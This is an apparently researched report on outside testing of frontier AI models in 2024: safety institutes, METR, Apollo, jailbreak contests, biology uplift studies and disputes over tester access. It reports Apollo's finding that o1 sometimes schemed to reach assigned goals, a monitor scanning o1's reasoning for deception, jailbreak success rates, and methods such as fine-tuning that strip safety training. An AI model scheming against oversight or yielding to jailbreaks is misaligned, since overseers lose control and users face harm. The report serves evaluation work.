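# Outside testing of frontier AI models in 2024: institutes, startups and disputes over access

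## Who tested AI models from outside in 2024

External evaluation is the testing of an AI model by people who do not work for its developer. During 2024 the British and American governments, a few nonprofits and several startups tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sometimes before public release. The developers named many of these testers in system cards, the reports they publish with a model on its safety tests and their results. Google had already begun working with outside groups in 2023, according to *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models. By the end of 2024 outside testing was common enough for people to argue about how much testers should see and who should pay them.

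### What counts as an outside test

System cards from 2024 mostly describe the developers' own tests. OpenAI staff measured each new model for dangerous abilities, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then rated the risk as low, medium, high or critical. Outside testers could add evidence but did not set the rating.

Developers also recruited individuals for red teaming, which means trying to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech. For o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, OpenAI (2024) asked members of its red-teaming network to chat with o1 and GPT-4o side by side, without knowing which was which. Among conversations where at least one answer seemed unsafe,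 they judged o1 safer in about 60% and GPT-4o safer in 28%. The testers came from outside the company, but OpenAI supplied the interface and the rating scale.

An external evaluator usually builds its own tests. OpenAI's *o1 system card* of September 2024, which covered the early releases o1-preview and o1-mini, distinguished such evaluators from red teamers. The red teamers probed the models for failures, while the "external evaluators" built suites of tests for dangers such as deception and automated AI research.

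Neither activity is an audit in the accounting sense, where an auditor checks a company's books against published rules and signs an opinion on whether they comply. GPT-4o's evaluators measured what the model could do and judged what that implied, but they had no published safety standard to check it against.

A pre-deployment test is one run before the public can use the model. Many external evaluations happen later. For example, the two outside evaluations in the GPT-4o card began after OpenAI had released the text version. An independent evaluation is an external evaluation in which the developer does not control the choice of tests, the tester's income or what the tester publishes. Developers used "independent" more loosely. In *Imagen 3* (2024), a report on an image generator, Google called its outside groups independent even though it paid them for their time.

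### Why developers let testers in

No British or American law required developers to let outsiders test their models in 2024. Access depended on voluntary promises, most of them made at or around international summits.

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Eleven countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed there to collaborate on safety evaluations. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*, published in May 2024, describes "real engagement" from the companies since the summit. By the time the report came out, the institute had tested one frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, before its release.

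A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, published a month later, shows their effect. Anthropic's own policy required a full round of dangerous-capability tests only when a new model reached a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of how much training has gone into a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell short of that threshold, but Anthropic tested it anyway. It gave as one reason its promises to the White House, the G7 and the Seoul summit to do targeted testing before any major release, and inviting outside testers was one way to keep those promises.

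The American arrangement was more formal. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Within months, the US and UK institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

Developers also had their own reasons for allowing outside testing. OpenAI wrote that outside assessments of GPT-4o added a layer of validation for the model's main risks. Google DeepMind researchers reported in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024) that giving third parties secure access had required new technical solutions but had yielded insights they could hardly have gained otherwise. The paper does not specify those insights, so the claim is hard to assess.

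### The testers

The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that began as a task force. When the task force's chair took office in June 2023, the responsible department employed one AI researcher. The task force became the institute that November, and by May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The US Department of Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in November 2023. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). American national laboratories, whose work includes nuclear weapons, also tested models.

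METR is a research nonprofit that studies whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. It began as a team within another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and separated in 2023. To test GPT-4o, for example, METR put the model in a simple scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and act in many steps) and gave it 86 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, research and general computer use. It then compared the model's results with those of people given various amounts of time. GPT-4o did not perform significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-4.

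Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023, specialises in a narrower danger it calls scheming, in which an AI system games the mechanisms meant to oversee it so that it can reach some goal. Apollo ran 14 tests, one of them from UK AISI, to see whether GPT-4o could reason about itself and about other people's beliefs, as a scheming model would need to. GPT-4o did well at answering questions about what others believed but poorly when it had to act on such reasoning. Apollo concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. But Apollo had put only modest effort into elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and other work needed to bring out the most a model can do, so the model may be more capable than its low scores suggest.

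Gray Swan AI, Haize Labs and Virtue AI are startups that test the security of AI models. Much of their work is on safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, and on jailbreaks, the prompts that get around those safeguards. Some of this work is automated. In its September system card, OpenAI reported that automated attacks had drawn useful answers to requests that had been refused. o1-preview resisted the attacks 44% of the time and o1-mini 15%. OpenAI credited the method to partner organisations but did not name them.

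### What the system cards recorded

Anthropic published its 2024 results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two addenda to its *Claude 3 Model Card*, on 20 June and 22 October. The second, *Model Card Addendum*, covers the upgraded model, which could operate a computer by reading screenshots. The table lists both addenda alongside OpenAI's three cards. Its last column lists the testers whom the developer named when describing their findings.

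| Model | Developer | Outside organisations named | What they tested | Findings described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June | Anthropic | UK AISI, METR | A near-final version before release (UK AISI); a first look at autonomous abilities (METR) | None |
| GPT-4o, August | OpenAI | METR, Apollo Research, Virtue AI | Long multi-step tasks (METR); abilities needed for scheming (Apollo); red teaming (Virtue AI) | METR, Apollo |
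| o1-preview and o1-mini, September | OpenAI | METR, Apollo Research, Faculty, Haize Labs, Gray Swan AI | Autonomous tasks and AI research (METR); scheming (Apollo); red teaming (the others) | METR, Apollo |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October | Anthropic | US AISI, UK AISI, METR | Joint pre-deployment test (the institutes); a separate assessment (METR) | None |
| o1, December | OpenAI | METR, Apollo Research, Gray Swan AI, Faculty, Haize Labs, Virtue AI, US AISI, UK AISI | Autonomous tasks (METR); scheming (Apollo); jailbreaks (Gray Swan); pre-deployment tests (the institutes); red teaming (the others) | METR, Apollo, Gray Swan |

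Anthropic named its testers but did not publish their findings. In June it added only that UK AISI had shared its results with US AISI, under a memorandum the two governments had signed in April. The October addendum also mentions a red-teaming exercise on computer use by an unnamed "independent third party". On 19 November, four weeks after the model's release, US AISI (2024) published the two institutes' joint report on it.

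Google described its outside testers as experts in fields such as societal harm or chemical and nuclear risk, drawn from universities, civil society and business. They had black-box access, meaning they could only send the model inputs and read its outputs. They designed their own methods within their field, then gave Google their analysis and the raw prompts and answers. Google continued the programme with Gemini 1.5 in 2024. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes its later form, in which Google reserved outside testing for the most capable models with the largest jumps in ability. The outside groups tested a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the final version, and at the time of the report none had tested the smaller Flash models.

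In its December card for o1, OpenAI names its outside testers but describes the work of only some of them. The acknowledgements list six red-teaming organisations. The chapter on external red teaming describes the methods and findings of Gray Swan, Apollo and METR, but not those of Haize Labs, Virtue AI or the British AI company Faculty. The list omits the two government institutes, though OpenAI mentions earlier in the card that they tested a version of o1 before release and that their evaluations are "not included in this report". Below the list, OpenAI adds that taking part "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI or OpenAI's policies", much the same sentence it had printed in its two earlier cards. A name in a system card is therefore evidence that somebody looked at some version of the model, but not that they were satisfied with it.

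It is not always clear which version of a model outside testers examined. METR evaluated an earlier checkpoint of o1, saved before training was complete. The blogger thezvi complained more broadly, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, that the tests in the card were largely not of o1. OpenAI had described the model in its own dangerous-capability tests as "near-final". On 11 December thezvi asked the company which parts of the card reflected the full o1, and two days later had received no substantive reply.

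These models are now far from the frontier. The research group Epoch AI ranks models by ability, and its *o1-preview* page lists that model as second of 71 at its release on 12 September 2024 and 151st of 247 now.

### The Gray Swan contest

Gray Swan runs an online arena in which members of the public compete to jailbreak AI models. OpenAI made o1 available there and chose three targets: violent content, self-harm content and malicious code. For violence and self-harm, an attempt counted as a success if OpenAI's moderation software gave o1's answer a score of 0.8 or more. Gray Swan's software evaluated the attempts to obtain malicious code.

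| Share of attempts that succeeded | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 6% | about 3.5% |
| Harmful answers to an image with text | 5% | about 4% |
| Malicious code | 5% | about 6% |

OpenAI's o1 did somewhat worse than GPT-4o on violence and self-harm, although the same system card presented the o1 family as the company's most robust to date. OpenAI said this was because, once an attacker had got past a refusal, o1 gave longer and more detailed answers, and more of them were severe enough to break its policies.

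The explanation is plausible because the grading used a cut-off of 0.8, so a vague harmful answer could go uncounted where a thorough one would not. Two models whose refusals fail equally often could therefore get different scores. Members of the red-teaming network also noticed that o1 gave more detailed answers to dangerous questions, though they rated it the safer model overall. But OpenAI did not report how often each model's refusals failed, which would show whether the explanation is right. It also did not report the number of attempts, so readers cannot tell whether a gap of 2.5 percentage points is more than chance. The explanation should not reassure users much either, since a jailbroken model is more dangerous when it gives fuller instructions.

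### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested a model to learn how to work together. They used Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had made public, so they did not need a developer to grant them access. They chose public benchmarks they knew were mostly too easy for the model, because they wanted to study the testing process rather than learn more about Llama. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise.

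One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. But the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, compared with 96.4% in the American test and 94.8% in the British one. The teams exchanged code and output logs and read through the transcripts together. The gap came from differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text it let the model write. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

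The gap on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, came from choices the teams had made on purpose. The score here is F1, the harmonic mean of precision P (how much of what the model returned was right) and recall R (how much of the right answer it returned):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and got 82.7. The same model's scores on the same public test varied by more than nine points because of the testers' effort and preferences. Safety tests meant to show whether a model falls below a danger threshold have the same problem, and testers who put in less work will tend to report that a model is safer.

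Only the American team ran the remaining benchmark, which covers fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The team had written all its examples of reasoning in English, and members of the network suggested that native speakers help write them in future. They also discussed having testers register their methods before a joint test and agree in advance how to report negative results. The institutes took these findings to the network's first meeting, in San Francisco on 20 November 2024.

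## Government tests: two safety institutes and two nuclear-weapons bodies

Four government bodies tested frontier models in 2024 or prepared to, using three kinds of test. The American and British safety institutes ran capability tests, which measure how many set tasks a model completes. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States, took on an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that oversees Los Alamos and the American nuclear stockpile, ran a classified test, in which people who know weapons secrets try to get dangerous information out of a model.

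A capability test can show how skilled a model is, but not whether it would help a person do more than they could without it. An uplift study measures that help directly, but it takes months and usually involves few people. In a classified test, experts can check a model's answers against real weapons knowledge, but the public can't verify the results.

### Capability tests

US AISI and UK AISI tested o1 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under their access agreements with the developers, following nearly the same procedure both times. They had each model for a limited period before its release. Staff first ran trial versions of their tests on a "development set" of practice tasks and checked the results for faults that might be lowering the model's performance. They adjusted prompts and software to fix these faults, then ran the full set of tests.

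The early version of o1 that OpenAI supplied had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and one round of fixes was not enough. Staff went back to the practice tasks, made more repairs and ran everything again (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). For each model, the institutes sent their first findings to the developer before release. The o1 report came out 13 days after the model, about half as long as the Sonnet report had taken.

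In most of the tests, the model worked through a scaffold, software that sent it a description of the task and the available tools. The scaffold turned each reply into a command, ran it in a sealed-off virtual machine and sent back the result. This cycle repeated until the model solved the task or ran out of steps. The cyber tasks were "capture the flag" puzzles, which require breaking into a system to find a hidden string of text. The institutes scored these by Pass@10, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in ten attempts.

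The table compares each model's score with the best score among the older or rival models that the institutes tested alongside it. The machine-learning score runs from 0% for no improvement on the starting program to 100% for the best human result.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet v best comparison | o1 v best comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, 40 public tasks (US) | 32.5% v 35% | 45% v 35% |
| Cyber, "technical non-expert" tasks (UK) | 90% v 82% | 79% v 90% |
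| Cyber, "apprentice" tasks (UK) | 36% v 29% | 46% or 36% v 46% |
| Biology, multiple-choice research questions (US) | about level, no overall score | about level, no overall score |
| Improving machine-learning programs (US) | 57% v 48% | 48% v 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% v 64% | 50% v 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% v 35% | 57% v 58% |

In biology, US AISI also compared the models with PhD-level experts, using human answers collected by the makers of the public benchmark LAB-Bench. Sonnet did much worse than the experts on questions about cloning DNA, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. It matched them on reading tables and slightly beat them on DNA and protein sequences, for which US AISI had given it software tools. With the same kind of tools, o1 trailed the experts on everything except tables, but it reached their level on cloning when US AISI took its most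 common answer from 20 tries. UK AISI did not publish its biology results for either model.

The institutes also found that attackers could routinely circumvent Sonnet's safeguards, and they did not test o1's.

Most of the gaps in the table are small, and the American cyber test shows how hard they are to interpret. For a test that a model passes or fails on each of N tasks, with a share p passed, the institutes' formula for the standard error in the o1 report comes to

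SE = √( p(1 − p) / (N − 1) )

The standard error is 8.0 percentage points for o1 (p = 0.45, N = 40) and 7.6 for the best rival, which scored 35%. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 11 points, more than the ten-point gap, and o1's lead would look like noise.

But the models attempted the same 40 tasks, so their scores are not independent. o1 solved 18, including every task that any rival solved. The best rival solved 14, so its results differed from o1's on four tasks, all in o1's favour. If two equally good models differed on four tasks, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four favoured o1. The evidence that o1 is better is therefore stronger than the error bars suggest, but not conclusive.

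The improvement was also narrow. The three tasks that only o1 solved were all in cryptography. It solved one in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in only one. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the official overview, describes o1 as largely on a par with the other models except in cryptography.

The British "apprentice" tasks, meant for someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, are a weaker basis for comparison. Sonnet scored 36% on them in November's report and 46% in December's, but the first report had 14 such tasks and the second had 13, so Sonnet may have solved only one more task, six instead of five. The December report also gives o1 two scores on these tasks: 46% in its summary, which would tie it with Sonnet, and 36% in its body, which would put it ten points behind. The official overview also has 36%, so that figure is more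 likely, though it doesn't match a whole number of tasks out of 13 (five would be 38%).

The machine-learning scores also changed. Sonnet's fell from 57% in November to 49% in December, after US AISI altered the number of attempts and the limits on each.

Both reports carry a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The disclaimer is justified, because a score on hacking puzzles does not measure how many criminals would use the model or what they could already do without it, and neither report sets a score above which a model would be too dangerous to release. A low score is also weak reassurance, because the institutes spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and more elicitation might have raised the score. UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities in the time it had.

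### An uplift study at Los Alamos

In both reports, US AISI recommended laboratory uplift studies as a better guide to biological risk than multiple-choice questions. One such study was already under way. In July 2024, OpenAI announced that it would work with Los Alamos to study whether GPT-4o, using its voice and vision, could help experts and novices with standard laboratory procedures (OpenAI, 2024). These might include growing cells or putting foreign genetic material into an organism. The tasks would be safe substitutes for more complex work that could also help someone make a weapon.

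Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) reported that an earlier evaluation had found GPT-4 gave a "mild uplift" in providing information relevant to biological threats. But the participants had only done written tasks, and someone who can describe a laboratory procedure correctly may still fail to carry it out with real samples.

The study that appeared in December 2025 was narrower than the announcement. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that included no experts. Its ten participants were Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a wet lab, where people handle liquids and biological samples. Five had the internet and ChatGPT running o1, a text-based reasoning model, and the other five had only the internet.

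The researchers changed the model because the first version did not work well. They began with a form of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech, but volunteers found it distracting and mostly relied on its text. Its instructions also kept mentioning a red button on equipment that had none. o1 seemed to solve these problems, though participants complained that its answers were too long and slowed them down.

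Each participant had up to two attempts at a three-day task. They had to insert a ring of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, make the bacteria produce proinsulin (a precursor of insulin), and prepare a sample in which a mass spectrometer could detect it.

| Result | o1 and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
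| Mass spectrometer confirmed proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The AI group did better on every measure, but the groups were tiny. If o1 made no difference, chance would still produce a first-attempt lead at least this large about a quarter of the time. A specialist helped participants in both groups when they got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference. Most of the control group eventually completed the task, so it was too easy to reveal much uplift.

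Romero-Severson and colleagues call their results consistent with uplift but say the study lacked the statistical power to establish it. Five months earlier, Los Alamos National Laboratory had described the findings less carefully. Its newsletter item *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) said that they "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors", and mentioned neither the number of participants nor the control group. Los Alamos paid for the pilot from its internal research programme, and OpenAI provided the models and technical help.

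*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got the goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

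The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, different results for one or two people could have put the AI group ahead. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

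In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This result makes a very large effect unlikely, but it does not rule out that AI made the novices somewhat worse. People with AI tended to get further into the procedures, however, and led at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

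The results also bear on the institutes' biology tests. Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, says the nonprofit chose its models partly for their scores on the cloning and protocol questions from LAB-Bench, which US AISI had used in 2024. But cloning was the only one of the five tasks at which people with AI succeeded less often than people without it, 16% against 18%. The models frequently gave AI users incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. For these novices, a model's high scores on cloning questions were a poor guide to how much it would help in the lab.

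Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance. They say people differ too much and laboratory work is too hard to score, so researchers learn more by observing closely where participants go wrong. The larger trial partly supports this view, since 153 people worked for eight weeks and its main result still depended on nine successes. But it did put a rough upper limit on the effect of AI, which a study of ten people cannot do.

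The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI developers. Both studies appeared too late to inform the release of the models they tested, which are now well behind the frontier.

### A classified test of nuclear knowledge

The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top Secret environment in April 2024. Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to take part in such an evaluation. The agency's staff red-teamed the model to see whether people could misuse it, for example to develop nuclear weapons. The pilot ran until February 2025 and came to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*.

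A company would struggle to run this test alone. A tester has to know whether an answer about weapon design is correct to judge whether it is dangerous, and much of the knowledge needed to check it is secret. The questions could also be sensitive, since they might reveal which details matter.

Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot found, but told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. The public still does not know how many questions the testers asked or how often Claude gave them anything useful. The pilot is evidence that both sides took the risk seriously, but not of how large the risk was.

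The partnership produced one tool that Anthropic could describe openly. After a year of red teaming, the NNSA gave the company an unclassified list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons development. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and benign. To avoid exposing users' chats or government secrets, the company tested it on invented prompts, and the NNSA checked that the classifier's labels matched the expected ones. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

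In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had labelled 96.2% of the test prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. These figures measure the classifier's accuracy, not what Claude knows about nuclear weapons.

They also imply something about the test. If every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, and h is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

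1 − 0.962 = h × (1 − 0.948)

which gives h ≈ 0.73. So nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, and a set of about 300 would have contained only some 80 benign ones. A filter that wrongly flags almost 4% of benign nuclear conversations could still get through 80 of them without an error about one time in 20. That matters because real users who mention nuclear weapons are overwhelmingly likely to be students, journalists or people following the news, and even a low error rate could bury the few dangerous conversations under false alarms.

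The classifier flagged harmless conversations about events in the Middle East when Anthropic ran it on a portion of real traffic. A second system cleared these conversations by reviewing groups of flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic wrote that the classifier performed well on real traffic but published no error rates for that traffic.

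Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, has a background in nuclear safety and considers the effort "security theater". In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Her objection is strong if the only danger is leaked secrets, but weaker if a model can help by explaining and combining public information. The NNSA's tests may well have shown which is true, but the results are not public.

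The partnership's future became uncertain in February 2026, when the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. The Energy Department responded by reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*.

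## Access: what testers were allowed to see

What outside testers can find depends on five aspects of their access: which version of the model the developer gives them, how deeply they can examine it, what they know about its training, how long they have, and what legal protection they receive.

Depth of access varies the most. Beyond black-box access, a developer can show testers the reasoning, hidden from users, that a model like o1 writes before its answer. It can also supply a version without safeguards, or let testers fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). At the deepest level, testers get the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Legal protection matters most to uninvited researchers, because the developer could close their accounts or sue them.

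### What METR and Apollo could see of o1

METR tested an earlier checkpoint of o1 on long computer tasks. In a simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than a publicly available model. METR then tailored the scaffold, for example by having o1 select among six options at each step. According to OpenAI's December card, o1 then did about as well as people given two hours per task. It also beat the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the comparison was uneven because Sonnet was still using the simple scaffold.

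Even with the tailored scaffold, METR judged that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious. In some, o1 had used the tools incorrectly and might otherwise have completed the task. Models learn in training to call tools in a particular format, and METR did not know which format o1 had learned.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let s be the share of attempts that succeeded, and f the share of probably spurious failures that would become successes after repairs. The repaired score is

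s′ = s + 0.7 × f × (1 − s)

With a hypothetical success rate of 40%, the score would rise to 61% if half of the spurious failures became successes, and to 82% if all of them did. The true share, f, is unknown, since some faults are hard to repair and some attempts would have failed later for another reason. The formula also leaves out any gains from fine-tuning the model.

METR did not treat its result as a good upper bound on o1's abilities, because a failure shows only that the model did not do a task with that scaffold in the time available. To argue that a model is incapable of something dangerous, testers need to have tried at least as hard as its future users will, and those users have months. In METR's tests, o1 had also succeeded at a reasoning task that no public model had solved. The American and British institutes faced similar limits in their joint test, which they ran over a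 limited period on a pre-deployment version of o1.

METR had even less time with o1-preview. It received an early version on 26 August 2024, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview on 3 September, and it stopped testing on 9 September, three days before the release. In those six days, a little work on the scaffold substantially raised o1-preview's performance, and only a small proportion of the remaining failures seemed to reflect fundamental limitations. In one arrangement, o1-preview and o1-mini advised other models instead of operating the tools themselves, and the combination roughly matched Sonnet. OpenAI reported in its September system card that METR could not confidently set an upper limit on either model's abilities.

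Apollo could not read o1's hidden reasoning. It found that o1 sometimes engaged in basic scheming when that was the best way to reach its assigned goal. Apollo could see what o1 did, but to learn why, it had to prompt for short summaries of o1's thinking, written by the same model whose honesty it was testing. The scheming rates Apollo measured could be too high, because some apparent scheming could have been confusion, or too low, because some runs that looked innocent could have included a plan that o1 considered and dropped.

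OpenAI could read the reasoning, and had GPT-4o search it for signs of deception. In September it reported that this monitor had flagged 811 of 102,443 responses, and in December it reported 180 flagged out of the same total. The December card attributes the responses to o1-preview in one sentence and to o1 in the next. Apollo could not check either count. Even with access, Apollo could not have been sure that the reasoning accurately reflected how the model thinks, which OpenAI itself calls an open question.

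### The British dispute of spring 2024

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and AI companies would work together on testing new models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given UK AISI pre-release access, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety summarised the report and the companies' replies in its newsletter.

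Anthropic released Claude 3 without giving the institute time to test it first. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should have to comply only with American rules. Unnamed people at the companies worried that testing could expose trade secrets or delay releases.

Meta's reply was a weak defence, since American law did not require outside testing either. Clark's was more reasonable, because UK AISI was a new body and neither side had an established procedure. But the difficulty did not last long, and by June the institute had tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

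The Center for AI Safety concluded that companies would not keep voluntary promises that conflicted with their business interests. It is unclear what the companies had promised, since nobody had published the text of an agreement. In the comments, the newsletter's writer first thought the companies had probably broken the spirit of a verbal agreement but no specific written commitment, and noted that their replies had not disputed that an agreement existed. A reader then suggested that the agreement was only to hold a session on safety testing at the summit. The writer agreed this was possible and said that, if so, the companies had not broken it.

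UK AISI had reported one pre-release test by May. This is consistent with Politico's claim that only one company had given access, but does not confirm it, because the institute did not name the model.

Even when a company provided a model, outsiders often had to guess how much access testers had. A June 2024 forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred that UK AISI had only shallow access to that model, reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. Anthropic had described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal. By contrast, Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The post's inference is weak because it rests on Anthropic's silence, but Anthropic could have settled the question by stating the level of access in its model card.

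### The case against black-box testing

Three months before the British dispute, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, had argued that testers needed more than a model's outputs. They use "audit" for any structured evaluation meant to identify risks. Three of them worked at Apollo, which stood to benefit from deeper access. They distinguish these kinds of access:

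| Access | What testers get | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to their prompts | Test questions and handwritten attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Attacks guided by that information |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis on the model without copying its weights | Fine-tuning, stronger attacks and study of the model's internal workings |
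| White-box | The weights themselves | The ability to copy the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Scrutiny of how the developer built and tested the model |

**Prompts alone cannot show that a model is safe.** Nobody can try every possible prompt, so testers must guess which ones matter. If a developer knows the test questions, it can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests as concrete evidence of how a particular system behaves, with fewer risks than deeper access. But it treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. Deeper access does not prove safety either. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have thoroughly explained only how networks perform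 simple tasks.

**Deeper access lets testers find failures that they would miss with prompts alone.** With the weights, a tester can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output, and so choose the next attack instead of guessing. Researchers used this method on an open model to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, then tried them on the closed models. Fine-tuning can also uncover abilities that a model's refusals hide, since a small number of harmful examples can undo most of its safety training.

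Testers can also look for information inside the model. Suppose they want to know whether it flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. With prompts alone, they can only collect examples of the model doing this or not doing it. With access to its internal workings, they can train a classifier to detect whether the model represents a user as conservative or liberal. If no classifier can detect this, that is stronger evidence than the examples that the model will not flatter users in this way.

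The advantage is smaller for language models than for image models, because text is made of separate words, which a tester cannot adjust by tiny amounts. Casper and colleagues concede that people write some of the most effective attacks by hand. A developer could also fairly object that ordinary users will never have the weights of a closed model with good security, but weights can leak, and OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5.

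Testers need to know how the developer built the model, as METR's trouble with tool formats illustrates. Developers can spend weeks or months finding settings that work for fine-tuning, so sharing them would save testers time and money. The developer's own test results would also help testers look for problems the developer had missed.

The main objection to sharing this information is that it includes trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that financial auditors handle confidential information under contracts, training and rules on conflicts of interest. They add that a developer's employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies recruit them. But American law backs the rules for financial auditors, and nothing similar covered AI testers in 2024. Casper and colleagues themselves doubt whether developers could enforce security rules on visiting auditors as firmly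 as on their own staff. OpenAI later shared sensitive information with METR for a test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post.

**Developers can give deeper access without losing control of the model.** Testers could run their analyses remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They could build their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. For full access, they could work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. The NNSA's classified tests of Claude show that a developer and a government can agree on a secure environment.

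Keeping the weights on a server does not guarantee that they stay secret. Inside a network, a weight w multiplies an incoming signal a. If testers can see both the signal and the product, they can recover the weight by division:

w = (w × a) / a

Casper and colleagues want a process for developers to challenge particular access requests. They say that designing remote access that is both flexible and secure is an open research problem, so this part of their case is more a proposal than an existing solution.

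Secure rooms cost money, and testing can delay a release. Staged access reduces the delay by letting testers start on early versions and repeat the most important tests on the final one. OpenAI's red teamers worked this way on o1, using successive versions from October to early December. But results from an early version may not hold for the finished model, so testers still need some time with it before release.

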